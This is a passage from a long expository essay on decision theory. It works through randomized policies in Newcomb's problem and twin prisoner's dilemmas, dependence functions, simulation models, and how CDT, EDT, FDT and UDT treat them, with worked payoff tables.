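In this version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p and the other box adds 5. At any given p, one-boxing averages 10p and taking both averages 10p + 5. The learner finds that taking both yields more and does it more often, which lowers p and all its future rewards. If it settles, it can only settle on taking both, which is worth 5, although always one-boxing is worth 10. The learner makes the same comparison as a CDT agent without having been given any theory of causation.

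Against an exact copy, a policy is ratifiable if and only if the two copies following it are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing alone. In the 5-2-1-0 game, the only such policy is defecting with probability 1. These learners could therefore settle only on a payoff of 1, below the 2.125 available at p = 3/4.

Learners can do better against Death, because tossing a fair coin is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. Whether a learner settles on that policy depends on how it turns estimates into choices. An "epsilon-greedy" agent almost always takes the action with the highest estimate and explores with a small probability. It never gives two actions equal probability, so it can't settle on the fair coin. Over many days it might stay half the time and flee half the time, but on each day it would be nearly certain to take one of the two actions, so Death would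 almost always predict its choice and meet it.

A "softmax" agent raises an action's probability smoothly as its estimate of the action's value rises, and becomes more decisive over time. Bell and colleagues simulated one in an asymmetric version of the story, in which going to Aleppo still yields some reward when Death is there. The best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and it is again the only ratifiable one. The agent reliably learned this policy if its decisiveness grew slowly enough.

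A ratifiable policy always exists when rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but a learner may not be able to reach it. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, and a softmax agent near that policy learns to move away from it. They prove that such an agent almost surely never settles on a policy. They suspect that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copies the agent's probabilities and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In their simulations, epsilon-greedy agents cycled among the three moves, and the cycles kept getting longer.

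The learner fails to one-box because it attaches values to actions. Bell and colleagues note that in most earlier work the learner attaches values to whole policies instead, and such a learner converges on the best of the policies it considers. However, it has to try out many different sets of probabilities or predict their results, which takes much more work than comparing two actions. Bell and colleagues leave open how practical this would be.

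## What if the other party follows the policy only in part?

Many parties fall between an exact copy, which adopts whatever probabilities the agent adopts, and a stranger, whose probabilities stay the same whatever the agent does. A sister may reason much as the agent does but be less decisive, or a predictor may run an unreliable simulation. Cooper and colleagues designed their dependence functions to cover such cases. These functions turn the agent's policy into action probabilities for each other party. All the parties still draw their actions independently.

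With two actions, a policy is a single number p and a dependence function is a curve F(p).

| Other party | Probability of cooperating, F(p) |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | p |
| Stranger who cooperates half the time | 1/2 |
| Copy who tosses a fair coin one time in five | 0.8p + 0.1 |
| Someone who simulates the agent three times and follows the majority | 3p² − 2p³ |

The exact copy's function is the identity, F(p) = p. Each party can have a different function. The agent's own act also has one, which is normally the identity but can differ if something interferes between her decision and her act.

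The 5-2-1-0 game shows what partial dependence does to the best policy. If the agent cooperates with probability p and her twin with probability F, the agent's expected payoff is 1 − p + 4F − 2pF. Suppose the twin follows the agent's policy with probability r and otherwise tosses a fair coin, so that F(p) = rp + (1 − r)/2. The payoff becomes

3 − 2r + (5r − 2)p − 2rp²,

which is highest at p = (5r − 2)/(4r) if r is above 0.4, and at p = 0 otherwise.

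| How often the twin follows the policy (r) | Agent's best probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | about 0.42 |
| 0.4 or less | 0 |

Much weaker dependence is enough in the million-dollar dilemma, where the agent should cooperate with certainty whenever r is above 0.001. At r = 0.001, a twin matches a deterministic agent with probability 0.5005, the threshold from the EDT agent's calculation.

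### Dorothea and Theodora

In Cooper and colleagues' main example, the police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other. But Theodora takes a sleeping drug that stops her forming memories, and she wakes to face the decision twice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if Theodora does so, and a further 2 if she herself defects. The value of a policy to Dorothea is therefore

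3 × (probability that Theodora cooperates twice) + 2 × (probability that Dorothea defects).

In one version, Dorothea also takes a drug, which has a 20% chance of confusing her and making her choose at random. If she adopts probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She believes that Theodora will cooperate twice with this same probability, which means cooperating with probability √(0.8p + 0.1) at each awakening. The value is

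3(0.8p + 0.1) + 2(0.9 − 0.8p) = 2.1 + 0.8p,

so Dorothea should cooperate with p = 1, which is worth 2.9. The drug weakens both sides of the trade equally. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.024 through Theodora and costs 0.016 through Dorothea's own act.

In the other version, Dorothea takes no drug and Theodora is the less decisive twin. At each awakening, Theodora cooperates with probability

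F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora cooperates five times in six if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, and one time in six if Dorothea is certain to defect. The value of p is now 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p).

| p | F(p) | Theodora cooperates twice | Value to Dorothea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 2.083 |
| 0.36 | 0.364 | 0.132 | 1.677 |
| 0.6 | 0.599 | 0.358 | 1.875 |
| 0.88 | 0.807 | 0.651 | 2.193 |
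| 1 | 0.833 | 0.694 | 2.083 |

The best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. The two deterministic policies tie at 25/12, and the worst policy is near p = 0.36. Randomizing at p = 0.88 helps because the curve is almost flat near p = 1. When Dorothea lowers p from 1 to 0.88, she gains 0.24 from defecting more often and loses only 0.13 through Theodora's response.

There is also a local maximum at p = 0, where the curve is flat again. There, a small increase in p directly lowers Dorothea's payoff by 2 per unit of probability and has almost no effect on Theodora. To find the better policy, Dorothea has to compare values across the whole range of p, as the agent in the $10-or-$20 problem did.

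### Modeling dependence with simulations

A curve like F(p) does not explain why Theodora responds to Dorothea's policy. Cooper and colleagues ask when one could explain such a curve by supposing that the other party simulates the agent. They want to know whether a CDT agent who is unsure if she is real or simulated can have a causal reason to follow the policy that is best ex ante.

For the indecisive Theodora, the explanation is simple. At each awakening, she simulates Dorothea three times, with an independent draw each time. She does what the majority of the simulations did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. At least two of the three cooperate with probability 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora cooperates with probability

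1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

The model is not unique, because Theodora could run a fourth simulation and ignore it. But Cooper and colleagues prove that such differences don't affect which policies their modified CDT permits.

Only some curves have an exact model of this kind. If the other party runs N simulations, each possible set of results has a probability such as p²(1 − p), and the other party responds to each set with some probability of cooperating. Its overall probability of cooperating is therefore a polynomial of degree at most N in p and 1 − p, with no negative coefficients. Any curve of this form has an exact model, provided that the probability of defecting has this form too.

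The test is easier with two actions. A polynomial dependence function has a simulation model if it never reaches 0 or 1 while p is strictly between 0 and 1. The only other polynomial dependence functions with a simulation model are the constants 0 and 1, which need no simulations.

The function 4p(1 − p) fails this test. It describes someone who is certain to cooperate if the agent tosses a fair coin, but never cooperates if the agent's policy is deterministic. Only someone who can read the agent's probabilities can respond this way. Someone who relied on samples of the agent's choices would have to defect after seeing only defections, since the agent might be one who always defects. But an agent who tosses a fair coin will sometimes produce only defections too, so this person could not be certain to cooperate with that agent.

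A predictor who has the agent's source code might run her once and read off her probabilities. Cooper and colleagues consider letting an agent who may be in that simulation treat her single act as her whole policy. Dorothea would then think cooperating raises Theodora's probability of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6, whatever p Dorothea had adopted. But near p = 1, a small change in p hardly affects Theodora. They reject this approach because it can rule out the best policy.

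Simulations can also be unreliable. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that if Newcomb's predictor runs several unreliable simulations to improve the prediction, the person choosing may do best to randomize. Suppose each simulation reverses her choice one time in ten, and the predictor goes with the majority. If she one-boxes with probability p, each simulation one-boxes with probability 0.8p + 0.1. With three simulations, she should still one-box with certainty, for an expected $972,000. With 101, she should one-box about 75% of the time, which is worth about $237 more than always one-boxing. If those 101 simulations were reliable, she should one-box only about 70% of the time, because she wouldn't need to offset their errors to keep a safe majority.

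### Curves that need an approximation

In the drugged version, Theodora's probability of cooperating at each awakening contains a square root, so it is not a polynomial and has no exact simulation model. Cooper and colleagues approximate it by having Theodora run N simulations and apply F to the fraction that cooperated. If three out of four cooperated, she would cooperate with probability F(0.75).

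At p = 1/2, Theodora should cooperate twice with probability 0.5. She does so with probability 0.40 when there is one simulation per awakening, 0.45 when there are two, and 0.48 when there are four. For any continuous dependence function, the largest error over all values of p shrinks to zero as N grows. The best policies in the approximate problems also converge to best policies in the original problem.

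That result doesn't rule out bad policies. The modified CDT permits a policy whenever the ex ante value has no upward slope there in any direction the agent could move. In the indecisive version, it therefore permits p = 0 and p ≈ 0.88, but also the worst policy, p ≈ 0.36, because the slope is zero at that minimum too. For exact copies, Tewolde and colleagues show that the permitted policies are the problem's Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points, which meet the standard slope conditions for a maximum. Every maximum meets these conditions, but other points can too.

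Approximation can make this worse, because an approximate curve may stay close to the true one and still have many tiny ripples, each with zero slope at its top and bottom. The right choice of ripples can make almost any policy the limit of permitted policies as the approximations improve. Only the best policies are such limits for every sequence of increasingly good approximations.

If the dependence function is differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can avoid this problem by matching only its value and slope at the policy the agent expects to follow. Suppose the drugged Dorothea expects to cooperate for certain. Then one simulation per awakening is enough. Theodora cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulation cooperates and 0.527 if it doesn't. This model is accurate near p = 1 but not at p = 0, where it gives 0.527 instead of 0.316. That error doesn't matter under CDT, because Dorothea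 only needs to work out whether a different act would be better given the policy she expects to follow. She would use a different model if she expected to follow another policy.

They also give a version without simulations, in which the agent's beliefs about where she is depend directly on how strongly each party responds to her policy. This version permits the same policies as the one with simulations, including all the best ones.

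### What fails when the dependence jumps

All these methods require a continuous dependence function. Cooper and colleagues show why with an example in which a predictor called the Demon poisons a bottle of wine if p, the probability that the agent's policy gives to drinking it, is greater than 0. Drinking good wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The probability of poison is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at every other p, so it is discontinuous at p = 0.

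The best policy is never to drink, since drinking with any positive probability p is worth −100p. But an agent who expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is safe. If she is the one holding the bottle, drinking would gain her 1. If she is instead the Demon's model of herself, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway. Under CDT, she should therefore drink.

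Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT cannot recommend abstaining, whatever she believes about where she is, provided that her beliefs meet two conditions. First, she must give some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and think that her choosing an act makes that copy more likely to perform it. Second, she must give no credence to situations that her policy rules out, such as holding a poisoned bottle when she never drinks.

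The difficulty remains however many simulations the Demon runs. Suppose the Demon poisons the wine if at least one of N simulations drinks. The policy's value is then p × (101(1 − p)^N − 100), which is highest when p is about 1/(202N). The agent should therefore drink with some tiny probability, because every simulation might abstain and leave the wine unpoisoned. Never drinking is best only if the Demon can detect any positive probability of drinking.

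Small jumps in the dependence function also cause problems. Suppose that the function rounds p down to the nearest multiple of 1/n. For large n, the result is almost an exact copy of p, but the function still jumps at each multiple of 1/n. Cooper and colleagues describe problems of this kind in which any beliefs that always let CDT permit the best policy also let it permit every policy strictly between 0 and 1.

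The reason is that all the policies on one step are equally good, and for a range of payoffs they are all best. The agent's beliefs about where she is can't depend on the payoffs, so she can be content with such a policy across the whole range only if she thinks her act makes no difference. She would then be content with it whatever the payoffs were.

These results limit what CDT can recommend, but anyone can still score a policy ex ante. An FDT or UDT agent who compares whole policies abstains from the wine without difficulty. However, a jump can leave her with no best policy, as when Newcomb's predictor requires p to exceed 1/2.

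### What fails when draws are linked

The framework also assumes that the draws are independent, and correlation between them can change the best policy. If the indecisive Theodora's two awakenings share a seed, she does the same thing both times. She then cooperates twice with probability F(p) instead of F(p)², and the value to Dorothea becomes 3F(p) + 2(1 − p). The best p falls from about 0.88 to about 0.79, and its value rises from 2.19 to 2.69. Correlation between Dorothea's draw and Theodora's would change neither the best p nor its value, because Dorothea's payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on Theodora's acts and a part that depends only on Dorothea's.

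Cooper and colleagues' results need this assumption, as the problem of the two boxes shows. When the draws match in that problem, the best ex ante policy is to take neither box, but CDT doesn't recommend it. Cooper and colleagues require that a policy still look best to an agent who expects to follow it. Dropping that requirement doesn't help, because no prior beliefs about her own choice would lead a CDT agent to take neither box.

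### Where the dependence function comes from

Cooper and colleagues take the dependence function as given. Dorothea's policy is evidence about Theodora's, and the function gives what Dorothea should expect of Theodora for each p. They deliberately don't specify what produces the connection. Their main text leaves out differences in observation, partly because twins in shoes of different colors see different things but may still reason alike.

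An EDT agent can use such a curve directly. An FDT agent needs to know what Theodora's probabilities would have been if Dorothea's decision function had returned a different p, and that may be a different curve. Cooper and colleagues mention a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on the agent's genes. The agent's policy is still evidence about the prediction, so their ex ante value favors one-boxing. But no commitment she makes after birth can causally affect the prediction. If the genes influence her choice without computing her decision, FDT should treat them like the smoking lesion and hold the prediction fixed.

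If the twins' shared upbringing explains the whole connection between them and neither twin's reasoning reflects the other's, an FDT agent would replace F(p) with a constant c. The value of a policy would then be 3c² + 2(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0, so she would defect. The evidence could be exactly the same as it was when the best p was 0.88.

In intermediate cases, the answer depends on how much of the connection is subjunctive. Suppose this fraction is k in the drugged version, so that raising p by one percentage point would raise Theodora's chance of cooperating twice by 0.8k points. Dorothea would then gain 0.024k through Theodora and lose 0.016 through her own act, so she should cooperate if k is more than 2/3 and defect if it is less.

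Neal also thinks that the source of the connection matters, but defends CDT. He argues that people should take both boxes when facing a realistic predictor, even one who exploits statistical patterns well enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts, and he argues that CDT then also recommends one-boxing, because the person can't tell whether she is the simulation. He treats the ordinary prisoner's dilemma like the statistical cases and recommends defecting.

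FDT does not need the agent to wonder whether she is a simulation. Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent in the simulation account can influence only one of the two, her physical act or the prediction, whereas in theories like FDT her choice settles both. To find k, Dorothea would therefore need to know both how often Theodora cooperates at each p and how Theodora reaches her decision.

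## Do independent draws leave the dependence with no practical force?

An agent can know exactly how her twin's probabilities depend on hers and still doubt that the dependence matters when she acts. Suppose the twins in the million-dollar dilemma each cooperate with probability 0.9, using separate coins, and both know this. The agent's draw doesn't affect her twin's, and it isn't evidence about it either, because the twin cooperates 90% of the time whatever the agent draws. So cooperating is worth $900,000 to the agent and defecting is worth $901,000, the same $1,000 advantage that a CDT agent sees at every probability. All she does in her room is cooperate or defect, so the shared policy seems to make no difference by the time she acts.

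Abram Demski's *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* proves something close to this. The agent chooses action probabilities, and she may give an action more than some small minimum probability only if no other action has a higher expected utility. She knows which probabilities she has adopted, and only those probabilities and chance influence her act. Under these conditions, CDT and EDT allow exactly the same policies. The two theories can disagree only if her act is evidence about something that influenced it, such as an algorithm she shares with her twin. Once she knows her probabilities, she learns nothing more about that algorithm from her act. Both theories then recommend defecting against a twin and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

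If the minimum probability is 0.01, each twin cooperates 1% of the time and expects $10,990. If both cooperated 99% of the time, each would expect $990,010.

Demski suggests handling such problems with other tools, including updateless reasoning, and doesn't conclude that policies make no difference. Demski also admits that letting the agent choose among probability distributions by their expected utility "would invalidate my conclusion". The post evaluates only actions because an agent who is certain which distribution she will adopt gives all the others probability zero, and so cannot condition on adopting them. FDT avoids this difficulty for EDT by intervening on the function's output, but that requires supposing that a function returned something it didn't.

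The objection would work just as well if the twins were deterministic. Suppose the agent already knows that their function returns "cooperate". Her twin will then cooperate, and if she holds that fixed, defecting would pay $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. An FDT agent replies that she is deciding the function's output, so she can't hold it fixed while she compares her options. She can give the same reply if the output is a probability. Coins make the objection more vivid, because an agent who follows the policy 0.9 sometimes defects, whereas a deterministic twin whose function returned "cooperate" could defect only by mistake.

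### Comparing draws and comparing policies

Imagine many pairs of twins. In half of the pairs, each twin cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other half, each cooperates with probability 0.2. All of the twins draw independently.

| Pairs | Twin cooperates, if agent cooperates | Twin cooperates, if agent defects | Agent's average, if she cooperates | Agent's average, if she defects | Agent's overall average |
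|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 90% | 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| p = 0.2 | 20% | 20% | $200,000 | $201,000 | $200,800 |
| All pairs | 77.3% | 27.8% | $772,727 | $278,778 | $550,450 |

Among pairs with the same policy, the draws have zero correlation and defectors earn $1,000 more than cooperators. Across all pairs, cooperators earn far more, because most of them belong to pairs that usually cooperate. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

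The objection compares two draws within one row, but an agent choosing a policy compares rows, and her twin's probability changes from row to row by exactly as much as her own. Each unit of p costs her $1,000 through her own act and brings her $1,000,000 through her twin's, for a net gain of $999,000. That $1,000,000 depends on p even though it doesn't depend on the outcome of her draw.

An agent who kept revising her policy by comparing draws would gradually lose money, even though she was right each time about which draw paid more. Suppose she starts by cooperating with probability p = 0.9, notices that defecting pays $1,000 more, and lowers p by 0.1. Her twin reasons identically and does the same. Each now expects $99,900 less than before, but defecting still pays $1,000 more than cooperating, so they lower p again. After nine revisions they always defect, and each gets $1,000.

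The learners Bell and colleagues studied go wrong in this way when they settle on taking both boxes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to build agents that evaluate policies more directly. It implements such an agent for simple repeated choices and Newcomb-like problems.

### How much noise can the dependence survive?

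Yudkowsky and Soares say that noise weakens the dependence without eliminating it. In the million-dollar dilemma, one can calculate by how much. Suppose the twins' function returns either "cooperate" or "defect", but each twin independently does the opposite with probability e. If the function returns "cooperate", each twin cooperates with probability 1 − e, and the agent expects 1,000 + 999,000(1 − e). If it returns "defect", she expects 1,000 + 999,000e. Choosing cooperation is therefore worth

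999,000(1 − 2e)

more than choosing defection.

| Probability of doing the opposite (e) | Twins act alike | Gain from choosing cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $999,000 |
| 0.1 | 82% | $799,200 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | $499,500 |
| 0.4 | 52% | $199,800 |
| 0.49 | 50.02% | $19,980 |
| 0.5 | 50% | $0 |

The twins' matching rate is a poor guide to what the dependence is worth, because it approaches one-half much faster than the gain approaches zero. At e = 0.25, the twins act alike only 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two strangers tossing fair coins, yet the choice is still worth half as much as it would be without noise. At e = 0.49, an observer would need to watch about 25 million pairs before the excess over 50% reached two standard errors, but the agent would still gain almost $20,000 by choosing to cooperate.

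The gain disappears only at e = 0.5, where the agent's choice no longer affects even her own act. Noise of this kind shrinks the $1,000 cost and the $1,000,000 benefit in the same proportion, so it never makes defection the better choice. In the 5-2-1-0 game, some noise even helps, because twins who choose "cooperate" but do the opposite a quarter of the time cooperate with probability 3/4, which is the best policy there.

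Noise that affects only the twin is more damaging, because it reduces the benefit of cooperating but not the cost. Let k be the slope of the dependence function, the change in the twin's probability of cooperating per unit change in the agent's probability, p. Raising p changes the agent's expected payoff by 1,000,000k − 1,000 per unit, so the threshold for cooperating is again k = 0.001. This threshold is low because the benefit is a thousand times the cost. In the 5-2-1-0 game, if the twin's probability is kp, so that she always defects if the agent always does, a little cooperation is better than none only if k is above 1/4.

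A low threshold doesn't help if k is zero. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that this is a danger for agents whose algorithms are similar but not identical. Such agents approximate FDT in different ways, and if each considers only what would follow from a different output of her own algorithm, they may not cooperate. The post argues for a version of FDT and UDT that conditions on the output, as one would on evidence, and says that this version cooperates robustly. If the post is right, many realistic twins have a problem, but independent draws don't cause it, because two such agents could fail to cooperate without tossing any coins.

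### What CDT and EDT recommend

CDT recommends defecting even if the agent chooses p instead of an act. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, prove a related result for agents who act repeatedly. An agent who intervenes on her whole future policy predicts her next observation exactly as she would if she intervened only on her next action. The later interventions give her no evidence about anything that has already happened.

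CDT's advice does depend on timing. In another of their examples, an agent facing Newcomb's problem can first pay $300,000 for a contract that charges her a further $2,000 if she takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs if the predictor has not yet predicted her choice, since signing can then affect the prediction. Evidential agents don't need the contract, because they expect to take one box anyway. Similarly, a CDT agent who could set her own p just before being copied would pay up to $999,000 to change it from 0 to 1, but a few minutes after the copying she would pay nothing.

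EDT's recommendation can depend on what the agent conditions on. Everitt and colleagues distinguish an "action-evidential" agent, who updates only on the action she is about to take, from a "policy-evidential" agent, who also updates on what she would do later. In their example, a parasite makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, or skip the doctor and perhaps meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent reflects that she would not pet a kitten, takes this as evidence that she doesn't have the parasite, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't update on what she would do if she met a kitten, so she pays for the test.

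Everitt and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, and their two versions of EDT agree when the agent has just one decision to make. To apply the distinction to the twins, we have to extend it and treat the adoption of p and the later draw as separate events. An EDT agent who conditions on adopting p expects 1,000 + 999,000p, so she sets p to 1. If she already knows p and conditions on her act, she prefers to defect.

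Between these cases is an agent who conditions on her act without being sure of p. Let μ be her average estimate of the shared probability and v the variance of her estimate. If she cooperates, her estimate of her twin's probability is higher than if she defects, by

v / (μ(1 − μ)).

This is also the correlation between the twins' acts, as far as she can tell. If she knows p, v and the correlation are both zero. If she considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, the correlation is 1/3. Her twin then cooperates with probability 2/3 if she cooperates and 1/3 if she defects, so she can expect about $666,667 from cooperating and $334,333 from defecting.

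She prefers to cooperate whenever the correlation exceeds 0.001. If her average estimate of p is 0.9, a standard deviation of one percentage point is enough. But this reason for cooperating weakens as she learns more about p. Suppose she starts with all values of p equally likely and then observes n of her own earlier draws, all made with the same p. The correlation is then 1/(n + 3), whatever she drew. It falls to 0.001 after 997 draws, and from the next draw onward she prefers to defect, although the payoffs and her resemblance to her twin have not changed.

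*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents who are uncertain about themselves in this way. Standard reinforcement learning treats an agent's policy as separate from the world it is learning about. In this theory, the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, and it has to learn which policy it is running. Its actions can then be evidence about similar agents, such as AI systems built from the same base model. Such an agent cooperates with an identical copy without supposing that any function returned an impossible value. Meulemans and colleagues describe this reasoning as evidential. As the calculation above shows, an agent's act is evidence about another agent's policy only if the first agent is still unsure of its own.

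An FDT agent's reason for cooperating doesn't weaken, because she isn't using her draw as evidence. She considers what both probabilities would be if the function returned a different p, and she can do this no matter how sure she is of which p it will return.

### Schwarz's criticism of FDT

Wolfgang Schwarz thinks this is the wrong question. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, based on a referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz points out that FDT evaluates an act by supposing that FDT recommends it, not that the agent performs it. In some problems, the act's whole value comes from scenarios in which the agent never performs it. Schwarz wants the theory to make this explicit.

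The gap between evaluating a policy and evaluating a single act is easy to see when the policy is randomized. An agent who cooperates with probability p = 0.9 draws "defect" with probability 0.1. The case for her policy rests on its average score over all four combinations of the twins' acts, including those in which she cooperates. That score doesn't measure whether defecting is good on the occasions when she draws it.

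Schwarz also asks why the supposition has to be mathematically impossible. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option, which is possible because agents of each kind could exist. For the twins, the supposition would be "I am the kind of agent who cooperates with probability 0.9". If the agent also supposes that her twin is of the same kind, she gets the same $1,000 cost and $1,000,000 benefit without supposing that a function returns something it doesn't. She would still have to justify extending the supposition to her twin, which is the hard part of the problem.

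Schwarz would not cooperate even then. Replying to a reader, Schwarz grants that twins who stay silent in the classic version of the dilemma fare better than twins who confess, but still thinks each should confess. Schwarz and FDT's defenders disagree about how to measure success. Schwarz prefers to compare theories across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. For the twins, that means comparing acts while holding the other twin's policy fixed, in which case defecting pays $1,000 more. FDT's defenders compare the average payoffs of agents with different policies.

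Both sides have the arithmetic right, so more arithmetic won't settle the matter. But it is odd to count the twin's policy among the circumstances an agent happens to face, because the same calculation produces both her policy and her twin's, perhaps at the same moment. A circumstance like the weather, by contrast, was in place before she began to think. FDT therefore has a better case here than in some of Schwarz's other examples, such as the one in which a person who is already being blackmailed refuses to pay because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed.

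Schwarz offers another way to get cooperative agents, which is to build CDT agents who care about others. In the million-dollar dilemma, cooperating costs the agent $1,000 and gives her twin $1,000,000. A CDT agent would therefore cooperate if she valued a dollar for her twin at more than a tenth of a cent for herself. This is the same 0.001 threshold as before, but it now applies to concern for the twin instead of dependence. Schwarz's proposal may well be good engineering advice, but it leaves open what two entirely selfish twins should do.

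### When the reasoning itself is random

The objection is harder to answer if chance enters while the twins are still thinking. Suppose chance affects which considerations come to mind and how long each twin dwells on them. Each then decides to cooperate or defect without ever calculating or adopting a probability. An observer of many such twins could work out how often they cooperate, but no twin sets that frequency, so advice about the best p seems to apply to no one.

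The advice could still influence the twins through whatever part of their thinking responds to reasons. Suppose each twin follows the shared reasoning with probability 1 − n and otherwise acts on private noise that makes either act equally likely. This is the earlier noise problem with e = n/2, so a shared conclusion in favor of cooperating is worth $999,000(1 − n) more than one in favor of defecting. Even if noise decides 99% of the time, the difference is $9,990. This holds even if neither twin thinks about probabilities, as long as a good argument for cooperating would make both more likely to cooperate.

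If noise determines every choice, the dependence has no practical force. CDT's advice has none either, because the agent can secure neither the extra $1,000 nor the $1,000,000. An objector who still wants to argue for defecting must accept that the agent can respond to reasons to some extent, and an exact copy can do so to the same extent.

Moving chance into the deliberation also undermines a premise of the original objection. Demski's proof requires that nothing except the agent's chosen probabilities and independent chance influences her act. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, calls this the hardest of the argument's assumptions to accept. It is plausible for a good random number generator, but much less plausible for the stray thoughts of two people with the same brain and memories. If those thoughts are correlated, each twin's act is evidence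 about the other's even after both know how often they cooperate.

Independent draws do cause trouble for FDT as published if the noise is a private seed that the agent treats as part of her observation. Suppose there are N equally likely seeds, and each twin receives one independently. The published formula evaluates cooperation by supposing that the function returns "cooperate" on the agent's particular seed. If outputs for other seeds stay fixed, this changes the other twin's act only if both have the same seed, which has probability 1/N. The agent therefore compares an expected benefit of $1,000,000/N with a cost of $1,000. With 16 seeds, her expected net gain from cooperating is $61,500. With more than 1,000 seeds, she defects. A realistic random number generator has far more seeds than that, so private randomness does leave the dependence with no practical force for an agent who reasons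 this way.

Choosing a whole policy solves the problem. Before she sees her seed, the agent considers what to do on each one. She and her twin each have a 1/N chance of receiving any given seed. If her policy is to cooperate on that seed, the expected benefit from her twin's cooperation is $1,000,000/N and the expected cost of her own is $1,000/N. Each seed on which the twins cooperate therefore adds $999,000/N, and cooperating on all of them adds $999,000. UDT 1.1 and the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer both choose policies this way, so they still account for the dependence however many seeds there are.

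### Where the objection is right

The objection is right about what each draw is worth. Demski describes a contrasting case in which an agent plays a matching game against someone who sees her move first. She always gets 0, and the other move would always have given her 1. A CDT agent who learns from this can come to value each move at 1/2, which is absurd, since she never gets anything. Demski suggests that an agent's estimates of what her options would bring should not be open to this kind of systematic correction. The twins' estimates pass this test. At p = 0.9, agents who cooperate actually average $900,000 and agents who defect average $901,000, so further experience would not correct either estimate.

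So an FDT agent can't defend a policy by saying that if she happens to draw "cooperate", her twin will too. The dependence also doesn't cover everything she might do. Suppose someone else has fixed both twins' probabilities of cooperating at 0.9, and has then given the agent alone two buttons that let her choose her act regardless of her coin. Her twin's situation doesn't reflect her choice of button, so she should press "defect" and expect $901,000. FDT and CDT agree about this.

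The answer changes if the twin has buttons too. Both twins then use the same reasoning to choose a button, so pressing "cooperate" gets the agent $1,000,000 and pressing "defect" gets her $1,000. If neither twin knows whether the other has buttons, the agent should press "cooperate" whenever the chance that her twin has them is more than one in a thousand.

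## Once the draw is known, why act on it?

In the 5-2-1-0 game, the twins do best if each tosses a coin that lands "cooperate" three times in four. Suppose one twin's coin has landed "cooperate". She can still put the coin away and defect. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives this as one reason why randomizing does not solve every hard decision problem, since in practice people can often renege and do the opposite of what the device shows.

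Reneging on the draw means following a different policy. If both twins obey every draw of "defect" but ignore one in three draws of "cooperate", each cooperates half the time and expects a payoff of 2 instead of 2.125. Reneging can also undo the independence of the draws. Joyce's example is a would-be assassin who may have a brain lesion that gives her the nerve to shoot but makes her miss. If she tosses a coin and then decides whether to obey it, the lesion can still influence what she does. Twins with the same temperament might likewise renege together, so their acts would be correlated even with independent coins.

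### The coin as one more observation

An updateless agent treats the result of the toss like any other observation. Before tossing, she considers what to do for each result, which gives her four deterministic policies. Her twin follows the same policy with a coin of her own.

| On "cooperate" | On "defect" | Chance that each cooperates | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defect | 3/4 | 2.125 |
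| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 1/4 | 1.625 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 1 |

Obeying the coin is best, so she adopts that policy. When the coin lands, she looks up the result and acts on it. She has no reason to repeat the comparison, because she made it knowing that the coin would land one way or the other. A policy of defying "cooperate" would move both twins from the first row to the last and lower her payoff by 1.125. A policy of defying "defect" would move them to the second row and lower her payoff by 0.125.

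This answer relies on the twin's policy changing along with the agent's. A CDT agent won't accept that, and will ask what she gains by obeying the draw this once if everything else stays the same. In some problems she gains nothing by disobeying it either, and the absent-minded driver is the best-known example.

### The driver reaches an exit

With payoffs of 0 for the first exit, 4 for the second and 1 for driving past both, the driver's best plan was to continue with probability 2/3 at each. Piccione and Rubinstein first present the puzzle without randomization, and in that version the driver wants to abandon either deterministic policy once he reaches an exit. His best plan is always to continue, which is worth 1. If he follows it, he thinks any exit he reaches is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth 2. But if his policy is to leave, he can be sure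 that he is at the first exit, where he should continue.

To see whether a coin helps, he needs to know how likely he is to be at each exit. That question resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin while Beauty sleeps. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and make her forget the first waking before the second. *Thirders* hold that on waking she should give heads probability 1/3, because only a third of wakings follow heads if the experiment is repeated many times. *Halfers* hold that she should give it 1/2, because she always knew she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin.

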